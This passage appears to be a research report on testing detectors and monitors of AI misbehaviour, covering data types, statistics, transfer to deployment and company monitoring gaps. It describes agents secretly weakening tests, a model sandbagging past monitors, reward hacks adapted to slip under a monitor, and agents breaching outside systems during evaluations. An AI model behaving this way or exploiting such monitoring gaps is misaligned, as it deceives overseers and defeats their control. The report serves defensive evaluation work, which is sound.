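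Comparing honest and deceptive characters also improved transfer on Mistral and Gemma models, but on Qwen it lowered the average AUROC from 0.559 to 0.453. The researchers later tried this method on eight data sets from a lie-detection competition with 30 entries. It would have placed 11th, while an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions would have placed 5th. So a method that transfers better in one set of tests may do worse in another.

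### Real campaigns run by different actors

Data from real adversaries have the same problem. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied accounts from 20 state-backed influence campaigns that Twitter identified and removed between 2018 and 2021. They matched these with ordinary accounts that posted about similar topics at a similar rate. The data are live-adjacent because the posts come from real use and Twitter identified the campaigns afterwards.

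Detectors that used the text of posts, how the posts spread, or both had average macro F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 when the training and test accounts belonged to the same state actor. The scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the test accounts belonged to a different actor. The test sets were balanced, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested published detectors on campaigns from later periods and from actors absent from the training data.

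| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Known actor, later period | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, which reads posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Propagation RNN, which follows how posts spread | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Coordination graph, which links accounts that behave alike | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter, which combines text with links between accounts | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

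All four detectors scored well on familiar campaigns, within 0.06 of one another. On new actors, the gap between the best and worst grew to 0.27. BERT was slightly better than the propagation detector on familiar campaigns but worse in every other column. Scores fell least for the two detectors that used links between accounts, perhaps because coordination changes less between campaigns than the topics of posts do.

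More varied training data helped here too. One of the researchers' own detectors scored 0.43 on new actors after training on a single campaign and 0.62 after training on 12. More recent data also helped. In tests on 2021 campaigns, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 when the researchers trained only on campaigns from 2018 and 2019, leaving out 2020.

Tian and Rizoiu could partly predict these failures without labels. They measured how much two groups of accounts differed in the emotion, type and timing of their posts. The more two groups differed, the less well detectors transferred between them (rank correlation −0.58). Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors transfer best between lies that look alike.

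The archive contains only campaigns that Twitter discovered, so campaigns it missed may differ even more from the training data. Opponents can also change their behaviour once they learn what a detector looks for, which could lower its performance further.

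## How to design a controlled comparison across the four kinds of data

Recall can easily differ by 20 points between two synthetic data sets, so a comparison of one synthetic set with one honeypot set is weak evidence about either kind of data. The two sets usually differ in the monitored model, the tasks and the length of the transcripts as well. A controlled comparison keeps these the same and uses enough data sets to separate the effect of the kind of data from ordinary variation between sets of the same kind.

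### Decisions to make before the test

The developer first sets one definition of the behaviour and one labelling rule for every data set. Suppose a company wants to detect coding agents that secretly weaken tests. It could label a transcript positive if the agent changed a test so that faulty code would pass and did not mention the change in its report. A reviewer can check both conditions without deciding what the agent intended. Reviewers should not know which kind of data a transcript comes from, because someone who knows that it comes from a sabotage test may read an innocent change as sabotage.

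Next, the developer freezes the detector, including its threshold and the exact wording of any prompt, because the prompt alone can greatly change the results. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts for spotting instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The model caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks, depending on the prompt, and the prompt that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless material.

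A developer comparing two detectors should set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while an existing text classifier, PromptGuard 2, caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. With its threshold set to give 0.4% false positives, the probe caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

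The monitored model, tasks, tools and transcript lengths should be the same in every kind of data. Real logs are the hardest to change, so it is usually easier to build the staged data to match them. Positives and negatives should also match each other. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes for harmful replies on four data sets. In three of them, each prompt appeared once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that recognised only the topic would do no better than chance.

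Each kind of data should include several independently built data sets that cover different situations, because changing only the model that writes them may add little variety. In Checkervarty's study, the behaviour and the test set accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in how much training data a probe needed. The model that generated the data, the monitored model and the level of detail in the generation prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

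The developer also keeps a final test set that nobody uses for training, choosing prompts or setting thresholds. Removing exact copies of training cases isn't enough if testers built several cases from the same request. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 long prompts containing attacks and excluded the 1,711 that matched requests in the short training data, which left 436.

Before opening the final test set, the developer writes down the main comparison, the metric, the rules for excluding cases and the smallest difference that would matter. Four kinds of data allow six pairwise comparisons. If the kinds did not really differ and the six tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by counting every pairwise comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

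A written plan also lets readers see what was later changed. Kramár and colleagues disclose that they raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the original weight seemed to produce extremely high miss rates. The change was reasonable, but it affected every threshold in the study.

### Crossing the source of the context with the source of the act

The four kinds of data differ in whether the context is staged or real, and in whether someone scripted the bad act or the subject chose it.

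| | Scripted act | Act chosen by the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Staged context | Synthetic | Honeypot |
| Real context | Canary (planted cases) | Live-adjacent |

Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic cases and 50% of live-adjacent ones. The live-adjacent cases may be harder because real contexts are messier, or because acts the model chooses are less predictable than scripted ones. The two results can't show which explanation is right, because both the context and the act changed. Adding canary and honeypot results helps only if the tasks, models and lengths match, because otherwise those differences could also affect the scores.

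With matched data, the developer can change the context and the act separately, as in this invented example:

| Recall | Scripted act | Act chosen by the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Staged context | 90% | 72% |
| Real context | 84% | 50% |

Moving the scripted act into a real context lowers recall by 6 percentage points. Letting the subject choose the act in a staged context lowers it by 18. If the two effects were additive, recall on chosen acts in real contexts would be 90 − 6 − 18 = 66%. It is 50%, so combining the two changes lowers recall by another 16 points. Perhaps subjects doing real work can hide their acts in ways that a staged task does not allow.

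A developer with only the synthetic, canary and honeypot results might have predicted 66%, and could not have told from those results that the prediction was too high. Measuring the extra drop also takes more data, because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting it takes about twice as many cases per cell as detecting a difference of the same size between two cells.

The comparison makes sense only if each row and column means the same thing throughout. The developer should insert the same scripted acts into staged and real transcripts, and give the same model the opportunity to misbehave in honeypots and in real use. Data that don't fit a single cell, such as runs with a hidden goal in the prompt or honeypots in a working codebase, need their own rows.

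### Which cells are hard to fill

A developer can make as many synthetic cases as the comparison needs, and as many canary cases too, given access to real logs.

The number of runs needed to collect honeypot positives depends on how often the model misbehaves. A developer needs about 199 positives from each kind of data to distinguish 90% recall from 80%, as calculated below. Collecting that many from honeypots takes about 8,000 runs if the model misbehaves in 2.5% of them, and about 100,000 if it misbehaves in 0.2%.

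The live-adjacent cell is usually the hardest to fill. The developer has to find the positives without relying on the detector under test, and reviewers who sample unflagged traffic at random will find very few rare acts. Even a fairly common fault can require a lot of data. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, so a developer would need about 565,000 replies to get 199 cases, and reviewers would still have to identify them. Reviewers may also find only the most obvious cases, which would make recall look too high.

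The developer could fill all four cells for a behaviour that is common in real use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. If the effects of context and choice roughly add together for that behaviour, the developer has some reason to expect the same for a rarer one. This is weak evidence if the rare behaviour involves concealment and the common one does not.

If the live-adjacent cell has too few positives, the developer should leave its recall blank in the published results but can still report the false positive rate.

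### The table to report

The main table should show which data the developer used to tune the detector as well as which data they used to test it. Tuning includes training the detector, choosing its prompt and setting its threshold. With four kinds of data, the full table has 16 rows. Here are four invented ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Tuned on | Tested on | Recall at the frozen threshold | False positive rate | AUROC |
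|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 90% (86–94) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |
| Synthetic | Canary | 97% (95–99) | 4.0% (3.6–4.4) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |
| Synthetic | Honeypot | 55% (48–62) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) |
| Honeypot | Honeypot | 60% (53–67) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |

The intervals assume that each test has 10,000 independent negatives and 740 positives, which count as only about 200 independent positives because many share a template. A real table should also give the number of data sets and templates used for each row, and show the results for each data set separately.

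The detector tuned on synthetic data catches 90% of synthetic cases but only 55% of honeypot cases. A detector tuned on honeypot data catches only 60% of new honeypot cases, so tuning on the wrong data accounts for about 5 points of the 35-point drop. The other 30 points arise because honeypot cases are harder for this type of detector, even after suitable tuning.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of how machine-learning models cope with changes in their data, recommends keeping the test data fixed when comparing models trained on different data. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, a model will do worse there even if it was trained on images from that region. Comparing a model's score in the test region with its score in the region where it was trained would therefore exaggerate the harm done by training it elsewhere.

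Checkervarty used the same kind of comparison for probes, including a set that checked whether a reply followed the user's instructions. After training on 590 synthetic conversations written from a general description, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.71. Probes trained on conversations from the test sets reached 0.98, so the low score came from the synthetic training data, not the difficulty of the task.

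Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others, using both generated conversations and conversations from existing data sets.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, existing data sets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that could harm someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

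The generated conversations correctly showed which behaviour's probes would transfer best, but overstated how well the probes would transfer. A table that gave only the ranking would hide the overstatement.

Developers will rarely have enough live-adjacent positives to train a detector on, but they can train it on synthetic data and set its threshold using harmless real traffic. This version should have its own row in the table, because it shows how much a developer can gain without any real positives.

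### A shifted threshold or lost separation

In the invented table, moving from synthetic to canary data raises recall from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate from 1% to 4%, while AUROC stays the same. This suggests that all the scores rose together, so a higher threshold would restore the original error rates.

On honeypot data, by contrast, the detector is worse at separating good cases from bad ones. Recall falls to 55% while the false positive rate stays at 1%, so no threshold can restore 90% recall without more false alarms.

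Both problems can occur together. To measure each one, the developer divides the new harmless cases in half, uses one half to find the threshold that restores the original false positive rate, and checks that rate on the other half. Then:

loss from the shifted threshold = recall at the reset threshold − recall at the frozen threshold

loss of separation = original recall − recall at the reset threshold.

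Suppose that, with the threshold frozen, recall falls from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%. If resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives raises recall to 80%, then 20 points of the fall came from the shifted threshold and 10 from the loss of separation. Both results should be reported, because a company that deployed the frozen threshold would have missed 40% of the cases.

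Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 score on each data set can be misleading. Fomin found that this threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets. It was 0.01 on BIPIA, a collection of prompts with hidden instructions, where using the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points. Because 95% of BIPIA's prompts are attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 0.98. The probe's AUROC on BIPIA was only 0.655, so it separated attacks from harmless prompts poorly at any threshold, and the problem was not just a badly shifted threshold.

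If a developer already has mismatched data, statistical methods can sometimes divide a drop in performance among its causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of a change in inputs from the effect of a change in how inputs relate to labels. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among several changes that happened together. These methods need some overlap between the data sets. If every staged transcript is short and every real one is long, reweighting the short ones cannot show the effect of length.

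### How many positives the comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two recalls, p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at 5% significance. If p̄ is their average, the usual approximation for the number of independent positives of each kind is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For recalls of 90% and 80%, n is about 199.

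Cases built from the same template are not independent. When each template has m cases, and ρ is the correlation between results on cases from the same template, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes this formula to Kish, a survey statistician. With 10 cases per template and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7.

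| Recalls to distinguish | Independent positives of each kind | Positives of each kind with 10 per template | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 2,539 | 254 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 737 | 74 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 230 | 23 |

New templates add much more information than extra cases from old ones. In the middle row, 199 templates with one case each are as informative as 74 templates with ten cases each. With 100 cases per template, the developer would still need 62 templates, and no number of cases per template would reduce that below 60. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, so the developer should estimate it in a pilot study.

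Ignoring that some questions share material can make results look far too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the usual standard error with one that accounts for related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large. The test would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

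The developer can calculate a confidence interval for recall by resampling whole templates, since resampling individual cases would ignore the links between cases from the same template. The developer draws templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates recall using every case from each template drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If both kinds of data use the same templates, the developer should draw the same ones for both in each repetition, so that differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out.

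Corrected standard errors work poorly with only a few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Data sets are also groups, and a developer will rarely have 50 of them. Recall across the six all-malicious data sets in Fomin's study had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With that much variation, a developer would need roughly 70 data sets of each kind to detect a 10-point difference in average recall between two kinds. If a single behaviour definition and matched tasks reduced the standard deviation to 10 points, about 16 of each kind would be enough.

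Most developers won't have 16 either. They can still compare the data sets they have, but they should not present the result as a difference between synthetic and honeypot data in general. Building both kinds from the same tasks helps here too, because the developer can compare results task by task.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes as a partial example

Kramár and colleagues used several features of a controlled comparison in their January 2026 study of Gemini probes. They kept the monitored model and target behaviour the same, chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, and left it unchanged for prompts of up to about a million tokens.

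The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, the researchers put harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of open-source code. They made the long harmless prompts in a similar way from real users' coding questions, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
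|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Sampling error can't explain why the attention probe misses a larger share of long attacks than short ones. Its published miss rates fit 43 misses among 431 short attacks and 203 among 231 long ones, though an appendix lists different totals. These inferred counts give 95% confidence intervals for the miss rate of about 8% to 13% for short attacks and 83% to 91% for long ones. Some long prompts may contain the same request in different positions. Even if there were only 77 different requests, each in three positions, the interval for long attacks would widen only to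 about 79% to 93%.

The version trained on long prompts shows that a probe of this type can detect attacks in them. This is close to the comparison that *WILDS* recommends, because the training data changed while the test data stayed at least similar. The test sets may have differed slightly, since 1.34% is not a possible miss rate for 231 attacks. The extra training also led the probe to flag 1.17% of the long harmless prompts, whereas the original flagged none.

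It is harder to tell whether the original probes needed a lower threshold or had lost the ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts. On long prompts, both the mean linear probe and the attention probe caught fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A general fall in scores would produce this pattern, but the probes could also have become worse at separating the two. The study reports no AUROC for these data, so readers can't calculate how much a lower threshold would have helped.

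How the mean linear probe works suggests that both may have happened. It scores every token and averages the scores. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token attack makes up one ten-thousandth of the tokens, so it hardly changes the final score. The rolling attention probe takes the highest average from any window of ten tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a high score in the same way. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed just 3.03% of the long attacks.

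Looking for the highest score can cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Another of the study's probes, which added up the highest token scores from each of 20 parts, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. It would have looked like the best detector if the study had reported only recall.

The test does not isolate the effect of length, though dilution is a plausible explanation for the decline. The long attacks were much longer than the short ones, but they also surrounded the request with code and used a different set of harmful requests. If the new requests were harder to recognise, some of the decline would have happened even in short prompts.

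The new requests were probably not much harder, because two other detectors, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the rolling attention probe, both missed a smaller share of the long attacks than of the short ones. But neither result separates the effect of length from the effect of surrounding a request with code.

A cleaner experiment would change one feature at a time:

| Version | Harmful requests | Surrounding code | Length |
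|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original short set | None | Short |
| B | Requests from the long set | None | Short |
| C | Requests from the long set | A small amount | Under 10,000 tokens |
| D | Requests from the long set | Several repositories | About 900,000 tokens |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the new requests, B with C the effect of adding code, and C with D the effect of length. Harmless requests should go through the same four versions, so that the researchers can reset the threshold at each step and calculate an AUROC.

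Even this experiment would fill only one cell of the crossed design, because all the attacks would still be synthetic. To fill the other cells, the researchers would need to plant attacks in real long conversations, give subjects a chance to attempt their own attacks, and find attacks that real users sent.

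## The argument from a test result to deployment, premise by premise

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the bad cases in a test and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A company that expects similar performance on its own agents' work is relying on five premises:

1. The tested cases cover the forms that the misbehaviour takes in deployment.
2. The detector responds to a given type of case in deployment as it did in the test.
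3. The harmless cases in the test resemble deployment traffic.
4. The people or models under observation don't act differently because of the test, or because the detector exists.
5. The company tested the same pipeline that it uses.

The argument also assumes that "misbehaviour" means the same thing in the test and in deployment. A failed premise can make one prediction wrong without affecting another. If the test's harmless cases are unrealistic, the predicted false positive rate may be wrong, but predicted recall at a fixed threshold is unaffected. The reverse holds if the test contains the wrong forms of misbehaviour.

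Researchers rarely write such premises down. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observed that work on generalising from experiments mostly lists what could go wrong and rarely states the conditions under which a result would carry over. They suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism. A developer that states the premises can look for evidence on each.

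### Coverage and reweighting

A test built from a list of misbehaviours contains only what is on the list. The most direct evidence that the list is adequate comes from real cases that the company found without the detector's help. Reviewers can sort those cases by type and check whether the test includes each type. The cases have to come from live-adjacent data, because in the other kinds of data a tester supplied the bad act or the opportunity for it. Honeypot runs can still reveal types of misbehaviour that nobody scripted.

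A test can include every type and still have them in the wrong proportions. Developers can correct for this by reweighting. If r is the detector's recall on a type of case and w is that type's share of the real positives, then

deployment recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

with one term for each type. Here is an invented example:

| Type of misbehaviour | Recall | Share of test positives | Share of deployment positives |
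|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Weakened tests | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| False progress reports | 60% | 10% | 40% |

Recall on the test set is 90%, but recall in deployment is

0.30 × 95% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 79.5%.

The recall figures can come from staged cases, but the deployment shares have to come from real use.

Reweighting fails for types that the test left out, because the developer has no recall figure for them. Suppose 30% of real positives belong to untested types and the detector catches 95% of the rest. If it misses every untested case, its total recall is 0.70 × 95% = 66.5%. If it catches them all, its total recall is 66.5% + 30% = 96.5%. In general, if u is the untested share and r is the recall on the tested types, total recall lies between

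(1 − u) × r and (1 − u) × r + u.

The gap between the two limits is always u, no matter how many cases of the tested types the developer adds. To guarantee 90% recall with this detector, a company would need the untested share to be no more than about 5%.

A developer can replace the limits with a rough guess by leaving out one known type at a time, as Zaro did with network attacks. Total recall in the example would be about 89% if recall on untested misbehaviour matched that of Zaro's best detector (76%), and about 73% if it matched that of the worst (23%). But the next unknown type may not resemble the known ones.

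The untested share is hard to estimate. If 3 of 20 confirmed real cases fit none of the tested types, the best estimate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the share were 38%, the lower limit on total recall would be 59%. The true share could be higher still, because reviewers are more likely to find the kinds of misbehaviour they already know about.

### Cases with the same label that are not alike

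Reweighting also assumes that recall on each type is the same in the test and in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim analyse this assumption under the name transportability. Their theory is about treatment effects, but the reasoning also applies to detectors.

In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles results across age groups, weighting each group by its share of New York's population. This is the same calculation as for deployment recall, with age groups in place of types of misbehaviour.

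Now suppose the researchers don't know anyone's age and group people by language skill instead. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it rises with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will tend to differ in age, so they may respond differently. Weighting the results by skill would then give the wrong answer.

A developer who sorts transcripts by length could make the same mistake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of open misbehaviour and 50% of concealed misbehaviour, whatever the transcript's length. If 80% of the bad acts in long transcripts are open in the test but only 30% are open in deployment, recall on long transcripts falls from 86% to 63.5%. A developer who relied on the test figure would overestimate recall on long transcripts by 22.5 points, even if they knew what share of deployment transcripts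 were long.

The developer could not discover this by comparing transcript lengths. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two different causal explanations can fit the same data and call for different corrections, so researchers need to know why two populations differ as well as how much. They propose drawing a diagram of the causes involved and marking every mechanism that might differ between the populations. Any mechanism left unmarked is assumed to be the same in both. A researcher can then use the diagram to work out whether a result carries over and which formula to use. If every mechanism might differ, the old experiment doesn't help, and researchers have to rely on what they can learn from the new population.

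For a monitor, the marked mechanisms might include the tools, the length of the task, the agent's motive and the model that runs the agent. The model matters because a newer one may be better at concealing the same act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, in ways that monitors designed to detect sandbagging missed. Recall measured on one model's sandbagging may therefore not hold for the next model.

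The crossed design described earlier can test this premise if the developer compares recall within each type. Similar recall on synthetic and canary cases would support the premise for scripted acts. For acts that the subject chooses, the developer would compare recall on honeypot cases with recall on confirmed real cases, but there may be too few real cases to show more than a large difference.

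### Clear-cut cases and ordinary traffic

Doctors face a similar problem when a diagnostic test does well in a study but worse in their own clinics. Ransohoff and Feinstein described one cause in 1978. If a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, the test can appear better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which had raised early hopes and then disappointed doctors.

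*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this happens. Many diseases have no sharp boundary, and every test has some measurement error, so people close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. A sample with few such people makes a test look more accurate. For instance, a pregnancy test would do better among visitors to an antenatal clinic, most of whom are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant, than among women in general, some of whom are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

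Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In the doctor's practice, 10% of patients with a cough or sore throat have such an infection. One study of the test compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Another study tested a cross-section of the general population.

| | Clinic comparison | General population |
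|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that a positive result is correct, at 10% prevalence | 78% | 50% |

Even after correcting for prevalence, a doctor who had only the clinic comparison would expect 78% of positive results to be right, when the true figure was 50%. The earlier arithmetic for AI monitors changed the prevalence but kept recall and the false positive rate fixed. In practice, all three can change together, because a population with fewer sick people often has a different mix of mild and severe cases.

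The effect also appears in some real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and a test's recall or false positive rate. They also cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure, but by only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

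Part of the problem comes from choosing sick and healthy people separately. UCSF's teaching material *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies designed this way often select people whose condition is more obvious than in practice. Test sets for AI monitors usually have the same design. Storf and colleagues, for example, excluded transcripts on which reasonable judges might disagree about whether the agent was scheming. This made their labels more reliable, but real agents also do borderline things, such as skipping a slow test and mentioning it only vaguely.

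A small amount of borderline work can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of clearly harmless transcripts and 5% of harmless ones that look suspicious. If 2% of the harmless traffic looks suspicious, the overall false positive rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%,

twice the rate on a test set with only clearly harmless transcripts.

Evidence for this premise is easier to get than for the others, because a silent run on live-adjacent data measures the false positive rate directly, so the developer does not have to argue that the invented negatives were realistic. But the run needs traffic from every product and season in which the detector will operate, since a month of coding sessions may not resemble a month of customer emails.

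### Subjects who react to the test or the detector

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so its test transcripts may not resemble its behaviour in deployment. A detector can also change the behaviour it is meant to detect just by being in use. Diagnostic medicine has no real equivalent of this, because using a new scanner doesn't change the form a tumour takes.

The nearest example in Pearl and Bareinboim's paper is a hypothetical trial showing that a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease. Other manufacturers then start selling products that lower cholesterol, which changes people's cholesterol levels, so researchers have to reassess the drug in the changed population. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a reweighting formula can still give the right answer for some kinds of change. But the manufacturers aren't trying to make the researchers'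 prediction fail, whereas someone who wants to misuse an AI system has a reason to avoid whatever the detector catches.

An adversary can do this without making any single type of case harder to detect. In the earlier example with three types of misbehaviour, recall in deployment was 79.5%. Suppose offenders learn that the detector is worst at catching false progress reports, and these rise to 70% of cases, while weakened tests fall to 20% and data theft to 10%. Recall then drops to 69.5%. If every offender switched to false progress reports, recall would fall to 60%, the lowest figure in the table. It could fall further if they invented a type that the developer had never tested. The deployment shares used for reweighting are therefore valid only for the period when the developer measured them.

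Anthropic's tests of its training-time monitoring give some idea of how large the effect could be. Charnock and colleagues report that this monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. In a harder test, a model adapted its hacks to the monitor, and about 40% of them scored below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial. A company could reasonably use the 90% figure to plan for accidental reward hacking, but that figure doesn't measure recall against a determined opponent.

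Falling recall doesn't always mean that a detector has become less useful. Suppose 60 careless and 40 careful offenders each commit one bad act, and a detector catches 95% of the careless acts and 50% of the careful ones. Its recall is 77%, and it misses 23 acts. Then 50 of the careless offenders hear about the detector and give up. Recall among the remaining 50 offenders is 59%, but the detector has deterred 50 acts and now misses 20.5 on average instead of 23.

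Honeypots can provide some evidence about these reactions. The tester tells the model in half of the runs that a monitor will read the transcript, then compares the two halves on how often the model misbehaves and how often the detector catches the misbehaviour. If neither rate changes, the premise has some support for that model. For human offenders, the company needs live-adjacent data from after the detector began blocking requests or triggering bans, including some bad cases found by means other than the detector. Introducing the detector for some accounts before others would help separate its effect from other changes over time. But offenders may learn more about a detector the longer it operates, so the company needs to repeat the comparison.

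### The tested pipeline and the one in use

A monitor's score on a file of transcripts does not measure the losses that occur before and after the monitor in the live process, and AI companies have published little about those losses.

In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed how AI companies assess the offline monitoring of their internal agents. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads an agent's transcript after the agent has acted, and people examine whatever it flags. According to the review, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, both Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do.

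Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard them. OpenAI reports how well its monitor agrees with employees' own reports, as mentioned earlier. GovAI points out that this agreement is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, suppose agents commit 100 bad acts, employees notice and report the 10 most obvious, and the monitor catches those 10 and 20 others. The monitor has caught everything employees reported, but its recall is 30%.

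GovAI concluded that outsiders couldn't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what the companies had published. It made five recommendations:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.
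4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that the company is worried about.

The first three figures matter because losses at each stage multiply. Suppose 95% of bad acts occur in monitored traffic, the monitor flags 80% of those, the filters pass 85% of the flagged cases to a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. The whole process catches

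0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 58%

of the bad acts, although the monitor's own recall is 80%. Even this figure would apply only to attacks like the synthetic ones, hence the last recommendation.

GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring. Google DeepMind has also published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*.

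Charnock and colleagues, in a paper led by GovAI researchers, collected disclosures that fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for one stage, but says it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises alerts and people review them. It also says it occasionally updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of activity goes unmonitored. That traffic could still contain much of the misbehaviour, since about half of all bad acts would happen there if they were 1,000 times as common in the unmonitored 0.1% as elsewhere. We also can't infer coverage in other categories from this figure. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, the monitors that read the agents' private reasoning weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI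 has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Anthropic has had similar gaps. Three of its models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations that, as Anthropic reports, ran without the classifiers and monitoring it usually deploys against misuse. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, and the review that found them began on 23 July, so they went undetected for at least 12 weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging that would have let reviewers find it later. Anthropic then used a model to search the affected conversations, and the model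 marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. The biology classifier's recall made no difference to any of this traffic, because the classifier could neither block a conversation nor alert anyone to it.

An outside tester can sometimes find such gaps before an incident exposes them. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agents other than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that it missed every call to a subagent, a helper that the main agent can start. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within a day of hearing about it. METR's public account doesn't mention any test of how people handled the alerts.

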